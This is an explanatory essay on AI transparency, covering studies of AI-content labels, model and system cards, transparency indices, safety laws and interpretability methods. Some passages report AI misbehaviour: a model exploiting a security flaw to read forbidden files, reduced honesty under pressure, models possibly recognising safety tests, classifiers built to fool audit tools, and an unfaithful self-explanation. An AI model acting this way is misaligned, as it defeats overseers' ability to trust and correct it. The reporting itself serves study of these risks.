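*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) uses the best sample, 3,861 adults in Britain from a panel recruited at random from postal addresses. In mid-2024, they all read an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC News page. For about half, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

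The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4 per cent of the scale's range. Interest in learning more about the policy fell by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Neither support for the policy nor concern about misinformation in general changed significantly. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about persuasion. These results suggest that labels will do little to protect voters from AI-written propaganda.

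The British researchers had also told half of the respondents beforehand what generative AI is and that news media had started to use it. This made the label less damaging, though the researchers had expected the opposite. The published figures imply that the label lowered scores by roughly 0.24 points among people who had not read this explanation and 0.08 among those who had. Surprise may therefore account for part of the drop, which may have shrunk since 2024 as people have got used to AI. The label named ChatGPT, so some respondents may have been reacting to that product.

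Labels on pictures have larger effects, at least when people are judging whether a picture shows something real. In April 2025, Pawelczyk and colleagues recruited 877 German Instagram users, average age 31, through an opt-in panel. Each saw 12 posts, six with authentic news photographs and six with images generated or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, were labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants then judged whether the event in each image had really happened.

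The "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the labelled images by 0.27 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.42), and the "Misleading" label lowered it by 0.28. Most of these images were fakes that fact-checkers had already identified, so the labels generally made people's beliefs more accurate. Seeing labelled images also raised belief in unlabelled ones by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the size of the labels' direct effect.

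*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments on political news posts, with 11,044 respondents. Labels made AI images seem less authentic, and labelling only some of them made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. The labels also reduced belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues designed their survey to separate the origin of an image from the truth of the claim beside it. In April 2025, they showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. An equal number of posts fell into each of four types, from true claims with human-made images to false claims with AI-made ones. A false claim with a genuine photograph, for example, concerned an unknown species in Chernobyl. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels, and a third saw labels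 that were wrong for a third of the posts. Compared with the first group, the groups with labels did as follows:

| Image | Claim | Effect of labels on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made | False | More |
| AI-made | True | Fewer |
| Human-made | False | Fewer |
| Human-made | True | No clear change |

Participants took the label as a sign that the claim was false and, to some extent, its absence as a sign that the claim was true. The benefit was small. Participants rejected 84.9 per cent of false claims with labelled AI images and 82.1 per cent of those with unlabelled AI images.

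The harm cancelled out this benefit, so labels did not help people tell truth from falsehood overall and may have made them slightly worse at it. The researchers measured *sensitivity*, which they calculated by converting the shares of true and false claims that a person believed into positions on a bell curve, then subtracting the second from the first. Discrimination is the same subtraction without the conversion. Average sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Given how reluctant participants were to believe anything, these averages correspond roughly to believing 41 per cent of true claims and 24 per cent of false ones without labels, and 40 and 25 per cent with them. Discrimination would then have fallen from about 0.17 to 0.15.

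Participants also kept relying on labels when a third of the labels were wrong, although the focus groups had predicted that errors would destroy their trust. But the survey took only about ten minutes, so participants had little time to discover the errors.

Treating a label as a sign of falsehood was a mistake in this experiment, because the researchers made AI images equally common beside true and false claims. This rule of thumb may work better elsewhere. The researchers took their posts from fact-checking sites, where they could not find enough true claims with AI images, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. That shortage is weak evidence that AI images usually accompany falsehoods, since fact-checkers seek out suspicious posts. But nobody has established that the rule is wrong on real social networks, and it will become less useful as more honest publishers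 use AI illustrations.

Labels may work differently on science texts. The Debrief reported on an experiment with more than 400 participants in which disclosing AI involvement lowered the credibility of correct information and raised that of misinformation. The second effect surprised the researchers and is the opposite of what Höltervennhoff and colleagues found for labelled images in their survey. If it holds up, labels may make people worse at judging some kinds of content.

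### Real news photographs that people take for AI

All of these results depend on people noticing the label. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) had 2,870 British adults read the same article about protests in California from the news site The Conversation. Some saw the original press photograph, with or without its credit line, and others saw a closely matched AI image, with or without a label. Participants could then ask for the site's newsletter, and afterwards they said whether they thought the image was AI-generated.

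Without a credit or label, 47.2 per cent of those who saw the real photograph and 45.8 per cent of those who saw the AI image said it was AI-generated. Participants had to answer yes or no, so these are the results one would expect if most of them were guessing. Crediting the photographer and the agency reduced the share who called the real photograph AI-generated only to 42.9 per cent. Labelling the AI image did help people recognise it.

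Between 36.5 and 39.3 per cent of each group wanted the newsletter, and neither the AI image nor the label had a measurable effect. But participants who believed the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even if the photograph was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs about the image drive their behaviour. That is plausible, but the researchers could not assign beliefs at random, and participants reported them only after deciding about the newsletter. Readers who already disliked the site may have been quicker to suspect it of using AI.

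The result means that news organisations that avoid AI images can still be suspected of using them. A newspaper that honestly labels its few AI illustrations may even benefit, if readers infer that its unlabelled pictures are real.

### What a missing label shows

That inference can be reasonable, and a short calculation shows when. Let a be the share of images that are AI-made and r the share of AI-made images that carry a label, and suppose that no human-made image carries one. Then the probability that an unlabelled image is AI-made is

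a(1 − r) ÷ [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)]

If 400 of 1,000 images are AI-made, the results are:

| AI images with a label | Unlabelled AI images | Unlabelled human-made images | Chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 360 | 600 | 37.5% |
| 50% | 200 | 600 | 25% |
| 90% | 40 | 600 | about 6% |

Without any labels, the chance would be 40 per cent, so in all three cases a reader is right to become more confident that an unlabelled picture is human-made. But they should become only slightly more confident if a tenth of AI images have labels, and much more confident if nine-tenths do. Readers cannot see how many AI images lack a label, so they cannot tell which case they are in.

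Half of the AI images in the German experiment had labels, as in the middle row. Six of the 12 images were authentic, as were six of the nine without labels, so the authentic share was 50 per cent overall and 67 per cent among unlabelled images. Participants' belief in the unlabelled images rose by only 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not know how many images were AI-made and could also judge each picture by its appearance, so they had no reason to raise their belief by the full 17 percentage points. Still, the increase looks too small rather than too large. It was statistically significant only for the authentic photographs, where it was justified, but the study was too small to show that belief in the unlabelled AI images rose any less.

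The calculation assumes that labels are missing at random, but people who want to deceive have a particular reason to avoid them. Suppose that 40 of the 400 AI images are deceptive and unlabelled, and that 90 per cent of the 360 harmless ones are labelled. That leaves 36 harmless and 40 deceptive AI images without labels, alongside the 600 human-made ones. The chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made is then 76 ÷ 676, or about 11 per cent, down from 40 per cent for all images. But the chance that it is a deceptive AI image is 40 ÷ 676, or about 6 per cent, up from 4 per cent. A reader can therefore conclude that an unlabelled image is probably human-made, but not that it is less likely to be an AI deception.

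An unlabelled post can also be false, though some participants in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues seem to have inferred that unlabelled posts were true. Even if every AI image had a label, a genuine photograph of a flood in another city could still illustrate a false report about Vienna.

### People who admit to using AI

Labels on pictures mostly concern a file, but when people admit to using AI, the audience also judges them. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann at the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found each time that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed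 AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less when the designers disclosed it.

Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when people said they had used it only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the result. Trust also fell among evaluators who often used AI themselves. It fell most when someone else exposed the AI use, for example with detection software.

*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, University of Arizona, 2025) explains the penalty by *legitimacy*, meaning whether people see a way of working as proper. Audiences still expect human effort in writing, thinking and inventing, so work seems less legitimate when its author mentions AI. This explanation concerns social norms more than quality, and the researchers accept that the penalty may fade as AI use becomes normal. That would fit the smaller effect of labels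 among British readers who had just read about AI.

Some of the lost trust may have been mistaken, so these results do not necessarily show that disclosure fails. If a student trusted the professor to read every essay personally, that trust was misplaced and the disclosure corrected it. If the student trusted the professor only to give fair grades, the use of AI matters only if it makes the grades less fair, and merely disclosing that use gives the student little information about fairness.

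Comparing people who disclose AI use with people who say nothing is also misleading. Schilke and Reimann cite a global survey of 13,000 people in which about half had used AI at work. Suppose that 50 of 100 employees used AI for a report and 10 of them say so. Among the 90 who say nothing, 40 also used it, or 44 per cent. An audience that trusts all 90 as if they had worked unaided trusts them too much, which puts the 10 who disclosed at a disadvantage. The real proportion for a given task could be much lower, since many people in the survey had used AI only for things like emails.

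The penalty for admitting to very minor use is harder to defend as a correction. If an author used AI only to check spelling, the text is still their own work. Some readers may doubt such a statement, with reason, since an author who used AI for everything could say the same. Others may assume that any use of AI means AI wrote everything. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study by Altay and Gilardi in which people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even true or human-written ones, because they assumed that AI had written the whole text.

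Disclosure lowers trust partly by correcting misplaced trust and partly by causing an overreaction, and the experiments cannot show how much of the loss comes from each. To find out, researchers would need to vary the quality of the work as well as the disclosure, and test whether trust changes with quality.

Either way, the penalty discourages people from disclosing AI use. If admitting to it lowers trust by 20 points and being exposed lowers trust by 40, a person who cares only about being trusted will stay silent unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. Schilke and Reimann suggest that employers could make disclosure compulsory and enforce it strictly, for instance with AI detectors. But detectors would also wrongly flag some people who had done the work themselves and had no AI use to disclose. Their other suggestion, a workplace that treats AI use as normal, would instead reduce the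 trust people lose by disclosing it.

### Origin, truth and quality

By the four tests, an accurate label is good evidence of whether AI made an item but poor evidence of whether the item is true, because a true post and a false one with the same AI picture get the same label. Readers still use the label to judge both, along with the author's effort and competence. In the German experiment, "AI-generated" and "Misleading" had nearly identical effects, although the first describes how someone made a picture and the second warns against believing it.

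Better wording might reduce the confusion. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* argues that labels should indicate whether a change matters to the audience, not only describe it technically. A platform could then distinguish a brightened sky from an invented flood. But somebody has to decide which changes matter, and many focus-group participants did not trust platforms with much simpler decisions. Judging whether a change is misleading is also a form of fact-checking, which takes time and expertise.

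Publishers can also mark what is genuine. Pawelczyk and colleagues mention "Human-made" labels as a possible remedy for the undeserved belief in unlabelled items, because a picture without either label would then look less like a verified one. The credit line in the British experiment suggests that a few words under a photograph are not enough. A provenance record can hold more detail, which for the picture of the flooded street could include the photographer's agency, the place and the date. A reader who trusts that agency would have a reason to believe the flood happened, provided that the record survives the upload and the platform shows it.

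## Model cards, system cards and public registers

Developers use longer documents, called model cards and system cards, to report what a label on an AI-generated picture leaves out, such as how often the AI makes mistakes. A *model card* covers one model, and a *system card* covers a whole product, including the safeguards around the model. Some governments also keep public registers of the algorithms they use. These cards and registers come closest to the full public record that participants in the BritainThinks study wanted to exist but did not expect to read.

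### The original model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record. Electronics manufacturers already published datasheets showing how their components performed under different test conditions, but AI companies had no similar practice. Researchers had found systematic errors in commercial face recognition only after it was in use.

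The card has nine sections. The right-hand column imagines a card for the Vienna bank's credit score.

| Section | What the developer states | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built it, when, version, type of model, licence, where to send questions | Version 4, decision trees, a contact address |
| Intended use | Intended uses and users, and uses that are out of scope | Consumer loans; not mortgages or hiring |
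| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect performance | Age, sex, type of employment |
| Metrics | Measures of error, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Share of good payers refused |
| Evaluation data | Test data, why the developer chose it and how they prepared it | 40,000 loans from 2023 |
| Training data | The same details if possible, otherwise at least the mix of groups | Loans from 2015 to 2022, 9 per cent to self-employed people |
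| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor alone and for combinations | Wrongful refusals by age, by sex and by both |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken to reduce them | Postcode may stand in for ethnicity |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing and advice for users | Not tested on recent immigrants |

The choice of metrics matters because different errors hurt different people. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the operators of a surveillance system may want it to miss nobody, while the people it watches may want no false alarms. They recommend reporting every type of error and stating which one the developer tried hardest to avoid. Under this advice, a model card for a credit-scoring model would report wrongful refusals as well as bad loans.

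Error rates for combined groups, such as younger women, can reveal differences that rates by sex or age alone hide. Suppose the bank tests its score on 1,000 people who would all have repaid, 250 in each of four groups. Using the score, it would wrongly refuse 25 younger women, 50 younger men, 50 older women and 25 older men. The error rate is 20 per cent for younger men and older women, but 10 per cent for younger women and older men. If the bank reported results only by sex and by age separately, every group would have an error rate of 15 per cent and the score would look fair.

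Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards as examples. One, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, showed that the program often wrongly labelled older men's faces as smiling. The other, for a program that detects abusive comments, compared two versions and showed that the earlier one performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model would also use its card, for instance to seek a remedy. However, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) cites a concern that cards serve practitioners and regulators better than they serve the people affected. Mitchell and colleagues also accepted that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. They did not expect anyone to standardise cards strictly enough to prevent misleading ones, at least in the near term, and also recommended outside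 audits.

### From two pages to more than two hundred

System cards for today's leading models differ from this design in content as well as length. A few error rates describe a credit-scoring model fairly well because it has one task, but general-purpose models have many, so their developers report dozens of tests. Much of each card covers whether the model could help someone build a weapon or might act against its instructions.

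Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is at least 210 pages long, including a four-page summary. (Anthropic released the next version on 9 November.) The two names refer to the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Anthropic gives vetted people and organisations access to Mythos, which has fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. The card meets the nine lay demands to very different degrees:

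| What people want | What the card offers |
|---|---|
| Notice that AI is involved | Nothing; this is up to whoever uses the model |
| Help in judging an answer | General test results, which cannot settle whether a particular answer is right |
| What not to use it for | A link to the company's usage policy, and a remark that quality varies by language |
| What happens to personal data | A paragraph on how Anthropic collects training data, but no section on users' conversations |
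| Purpose and whose interests it serves | The model's strengths and intended values, but not why a bank or hospital would use it |
| A usable reason for a decision | Nothing |
| A human who can review a decision | A link to customer support |
| Evidence that it works and that somebody checks | Most of the document |
| A full public record | Long accounts of tests, a short one of training data, no section on computing power or energy |

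Some of these gaps are reasonable, because Anthropic cannot tell a loan applicant why a bank refused her or announce that a hospital is using AI. But it could say more about its training data, which it describes as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, other datasets and AI-generated text.

The space each topic gets also differs from lay priorities. The assessment of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as people intend, takes up 49 pages, capabilities 40, and the model's possible welfare 27. The subsection on factual hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, is about one page long, though the capabilities chapter also has results on health questions and professional work. In the summary, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and so gives more right answers and more wrong ones. The summary doesn't give figures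 for either increase.

Anthropic also reports unfavourable results. The model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and an outside tester saw it exploit a security flaw to read files it was not supposed to reach. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". These admissions make the card better evidence than an advertisement, because a worse model would probably have led to a worse report. But Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and a company could admit to small faults while hiding a serious one.

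OpenAI's short *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra makes seven points, including that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor, but none concerns factual accuracy or users' privacy. The full *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is 28,000 words long, or almost two hours' reading at 250 words a minute, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that turns the documents for 28 models into trading cards. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of the limitations of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

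Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* has summary tables that look more like the original model card. But the entry on Claude Opus 4.7's capabilities only refers readers to section 8 of the full system card.

### How complete the documents are

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the models that developers had uploaded to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by October 2022. Fewer than half of the roughly 75,000 models had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The researchers used keywords to check which sections each of the 32,111 cards contained:

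| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually explained how they had made a model but seldom how well it worked. Those who reported test results tended to give overall figures instead of the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted. Automated tools wrote about 85 per cent of the sections on environmental impact. These findings predate the chatbot boom and cover many hobby projects, so they are weak evidence about large companies today.

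*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) graded 13 large developers on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model (such as data and computing power), 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six from public sources, using an AI agent to help with the search. Two people graded each item independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. Companies could then object or publish more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

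The final average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

This fall is partly due to changes in the index, so it does not mean that companies disclosed 17 per cent less. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. In 2024, every company in the index had written its own report. The companies also changed, and the two lowest scorers were new. Without them, the average would have been about 45.5 and the fall about 12 points. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

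Companies scored lowest on the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15 per cent of the available points on average. They averaged 25 per cent for data on how people use the models, 26 per cent for computing power and 29 per cent for the models' impact. Anthropic and OpenAI earned no points for data properties or computing power.

Companies disclosed more about accuracy, which the chatbot users surveyed by Smith and colleagues cared about most, but outsiders can rarely check the results. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM provided the code and prompts needed to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell whether a model worked out the answers or had seen them before.

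The index measures how much a company discloses, not whether its model is good or its statements are true. A company earns the same point whether it reports emissions of 2,000 tonnes or 2 million, and it can even earn the point by stating that it lacks the figure and naming the supplier that has it. IBM's score of 95 therefore does not show that its model is more accurate than one from OpenAI. Some indicators give points for reproducible evaluations or outside access to the data, which help people assess what a company discloses. These are among the points that companies most often miss.

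### Reasons for withholding information

Smith and colleagues list reasons companies may have for withholding information, including competition, intellectual property, legal risk, safety, security and privacy. Wan and colleagues add that companies publish capability results partly because these help sell the product, while reports of risks could be used against them in court.

Security is a good reason to keep some details secret, but not to withhold all information on the subject. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft in enough detail to earn the point. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not answering other questions.

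The effect of disclosure on competition is harder to judge. IBM earned every point for data, computing power and other inputs, and disclosed that one of its models cost about $10 million. This shows that a company can publish such information and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value documentation more than consumers do, and a company that spends billions on computing power has more to lose if rivals can work out its strategy. Publishing only the total training compute for each model would reveal less than a full technical description. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that companies could publish this figure right away, since they already know it.

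Legal risk gives companies a reason not to disclose their training data. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, according to Wan and colleagues. But that risk is hardly a reason for the public to accept companies' silence, because an author who suspects that a company has used their books without permission needs this information.

### Safety frameworks required by law

Some disclosures are now mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require the same of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

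A framework sets out in advance how a company will test for severe dangers and respond to the results, which a system card then reports. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It therefore kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. Without a threshold set beforehand, a company could decide after each test that the result was acceptable. It can still rewrite its framework, but others can compare the old version with the new one.

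California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York requires them to do so within 72 hours. New York can fine companies up to $1 million for a first violation. SB 53 lets companies black out trade secrets and security-sensitive passages in the documents they publish, but they must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

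These frameworks are of little use to the Vienna applicant, even if the bank's chatbot runs on one of the models they cover. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A model could meet every requirement in its framework and still wrongly reject thousands of loan applicants.

### A register in two tiers

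Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies fill in a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with people directly. The first tier of each record is a short, plain-language description of what the tool does and why the organisation uses it. The second tier details who is responsible for the tool, how staff use its results, what data and model are involved, and what risks the organisation has identified. The government publishes the records on its website.

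The standard dates from 2021. The government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024, but they were slow to comply. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 records had appeared by that January. Departments have published more since.

The two tiers resemble the design from the BritainThinks study, except that participants there wanted organisations to give the first tier to everyone affected. The register publishes both tiers on its website, so people will look for the short description only if they already suspect that an algorithm was involved. BritainThinks had warned that publishing information was unlikely to have much effect on public knowledge or trust, because few people would know to look for it. The number of records shows how far departments have complied, but not whether anyone uses the records.

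### Documents that few people read

Most AI users have never heard of system cards or model cards. Smith and colleagues found that 29 per cent of end-users knew of system cards or had used them, compared with 73 per cent of builders. For model cards, the figures were 32 and 76 per cent. Policymakers were close to builders, at 68 and 70 per cent. End-users who knew of system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with the builders' 80. The general public probably knows even less about these documents, since all the end-users in the study already used generative AI.

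These documents can therefore give few lay people a direct reason for trust. They may still be useful if journalists and researchers read them, which many of the British participants expected them to do.

Some people do read system cards closely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, goes through new ones section by section. In a heading in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of gaslighting readers about a particular risk. In the earlier *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's much shorter card for that model "stingy".

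An episode in June 2026 shows what such readers can find. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and that day a reader on the forum Hacker News quoted a passage about a new safeguard. It would make the model less effective at helping people develop advanced AI models. Unlike the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, it would not be visible to users, so someone who received a poor answer could not have known why without reading the card. Two days later, Anthropic revised the card. According to the change log, the safeguard now switched the user to a different Claude model and was of the same kind as the others. Anthropic did not say in the change log whether criticism prompted the change, but without the card, outsiders might not have known about the original safeguard.

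Developers also seem to notice model cards. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had little or no documentation, and compared them with 92 similar models. Weekly downloads of the 42 models rose moderately. Some developers may have learned from the card that a model suited their task, while others may simply have been impressed by a long card. To distinguish these explanations, which download figures alone can't do, the researchers would have had to add equally good cards to bad models.

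A document can matter even if nobody reads it when it comes out. If a company claims in writing that it tested for a danger, and it emerges after an accident that it did not, a court or regulator can use the claim against it. This gives the company a reason to be truthful from the start, if the law punishes false statements.

Relying on expert readers has limits, though. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, another close reading of the June card, reports skipping parts of the card's 319 pages. A longer card can contain more evidence but also make an important sentence easier to miss. Readers can notice that a claim is vague or contradicts an earlier card, but they usually can't repeat a test that the company ran on its own computers. They also concentrate on the most famous models, and a newsletter writer is unlikely to examine an Austrian lender's credit score.

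## What interpretability research can read from a model

Model cards and system cards mostly report how a model behaves in tests, while interpretability researchers study what happens inside it. Their work could let an expert check whether the reason a bank gives for a refusal is the real one, or whether a chatbot behaved well in a safety test only because it recognised the test. The researchers measure how much each input contributed to an output, trace the steps between input and output, or read the reasoning that some models write before they answer.

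### Dividing up a loan score

*Feature attribution* takes a trained model and a single case, such as the Vienna applicant's, and scores how much each input contributed to the result. It addresses her question about which of her data mattered. The best-known version uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Imagine telling the model one fact about the applicant at a time and noting how far the score rises with each. The rise can depend on the order, so Shapley's rule takes the average over all possible orders. The share of input i is

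φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of inputs and v(S) is the score when the model knows only the inputs in the set S. The sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the second is how much i adds at that point.

Suppose the model uses only an applicant's income and credit history. Its score is 40 with neither input, 60 with income alone, 50 with credit history alone, and 90 with both.

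| Order | Income adds | Credit history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 − 40 = 20 | 90 − 60 = 30 |
| Credit history first | 90 − 50 = 40 | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The shares add up to 50, the gap between the starting score of 40 and her score of 90. But income alone adds only 20 points, and credit history alone adds only 10. The other 20 come from combining the two, and the rule splits them equally between the inputs.

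If the bank lends only to people who score 100 or more, it refuses the applicant, who may then read that her income contributed 30 points and her credit history 20. Both numbers are positive, so they hardly explain the refusal, and they don't show what she should change. Another €200 a month might add 15 points or none. The calculation doesn't show which, because it compares her income with no information about income, not with a slightly higher income. To find out, the bank would have to run the model again with the higher figure, much as the Court of Justice suggested.

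A wrong score can be divided into shares in the same way as a right one. If the credit agency has confused her with someone else, the 20 points accurately report how much credit history contributed to her score, but the history isn't hers. She might still catch the mistake if she has never missed a payment and wonders why her history counts for so little.

Most models cannot run with the income left blank, so to calculate a score "without" it, the software fills in a substitute, such as the average applicant's income. Suppose it uses the income and history of a typical successful customer, who scores 110. With the applicant's income and the customer's history the score is 98, and with her history and the customer's income it is 106. Her income's share is now ½ × [(98 − 110) + (90 − 106)] = −14, and her history's share is −6. The model and her score of 90 haven't changed, but her income now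 counts against her instead of for her. Both results are correct. The negative shares come closer to answering her question of why the bank refused her instead of accepting her, but she can't interpret either set unless the bank tells her what it compared her with.

For pictures, the result is usually a *saliency map*, which highlights the areas that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until it could no longer recognise anything, and drew the maps again. Some methods produced very different maps, but others, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps as before, apparently because they mostly pick out edges in the picture. A doctor who sees a tumour outlined on a scan could therefore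 be looking at an outline that a useless model would also have produced. Such a map fails the test of whether the information would differ if the system were bad.

A dishonest company could also manipulate attributions, as Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). The paper tested two popular attribution tools, LIME and SHAP (which estimates Shapley values). Both run a model on many altered versions of a case, and these often look unlike any real person. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that judged real people by a sensitive trait such as race but switched to a rule based on a harmless factor whenever they detected an artificial case. The tools usually named the harmless factor as the reason for the decision. An auditor who compared the classifiers' decisions about real people of different races would have found the discrimination without any attribution tool.

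### Tracing the steps inside a language model

Attribution leaves out everything between input and output. In a language model, many layers lie between the two, and each turns the text so far into a long list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers who study internal mechanisms use the activations from a prompt to try to diagram the concepts involved and how they affect each other. Lay people rarely ask for such a diagram, but it is relevant to their wish for evidence that somebody competent is checking how a system works.

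Many researchers gave up on studying models by finding what makes each artificial neuron respond, because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons.

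A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. It converts a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of *features*, f, and then tries to rebuild the original list from them. Training typically minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets how strict this penalty is. As a result, only a few features are active for any given piece of text. Researchers look at the passages that activate a feature most and give it a label such as "Texas". The label is their interpretation, and it may be too broad or too narrow.

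Knowing which features are active does not show how one leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, developed *attribution graphs* for this purpose. In a companion paper, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's products. They worked as follows:

1. They trained a replacement model, related to a sparse autoencoder, in which 30 million features imitate the work of the original neurons.
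2. They ran a prompt through it and recorded the active features. Wherever the replacement differed from the original, they added an "error node", which nobody can interpret.
3. They calculated how strongly each feature affected later features and the output, and removed the weak connections.
4. They grouped related features by hand to get a simple diagram.
5. They returned to the original model, suppressed or swapped a group of features, and checked whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

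Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, because the result comes from the original model and not only from the replacement model.

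They also asked the model to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. The model used two routes at once. One produced an estimate near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. Combining these results gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

That is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while learning to add through a separate process that nobody designed step by step. The model could therefore give a false explanation without intending to deceive. Someone checking the explanation would have found no error, because every step is valid arithmetic and the result, 95, is correct.

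Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. Even then, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Anthropic estimated that a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. At three hours per 50 words, a 5,000-word conversation would take 300 hours, or more if the effort grows faster than the length.

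Those figures date from 2025, and researchers have since tried other approaches. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known tangled network. After some ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the broader claim, that researchers can study neurons directly, as a working hypothesis. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether single neurons are useful in practice. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

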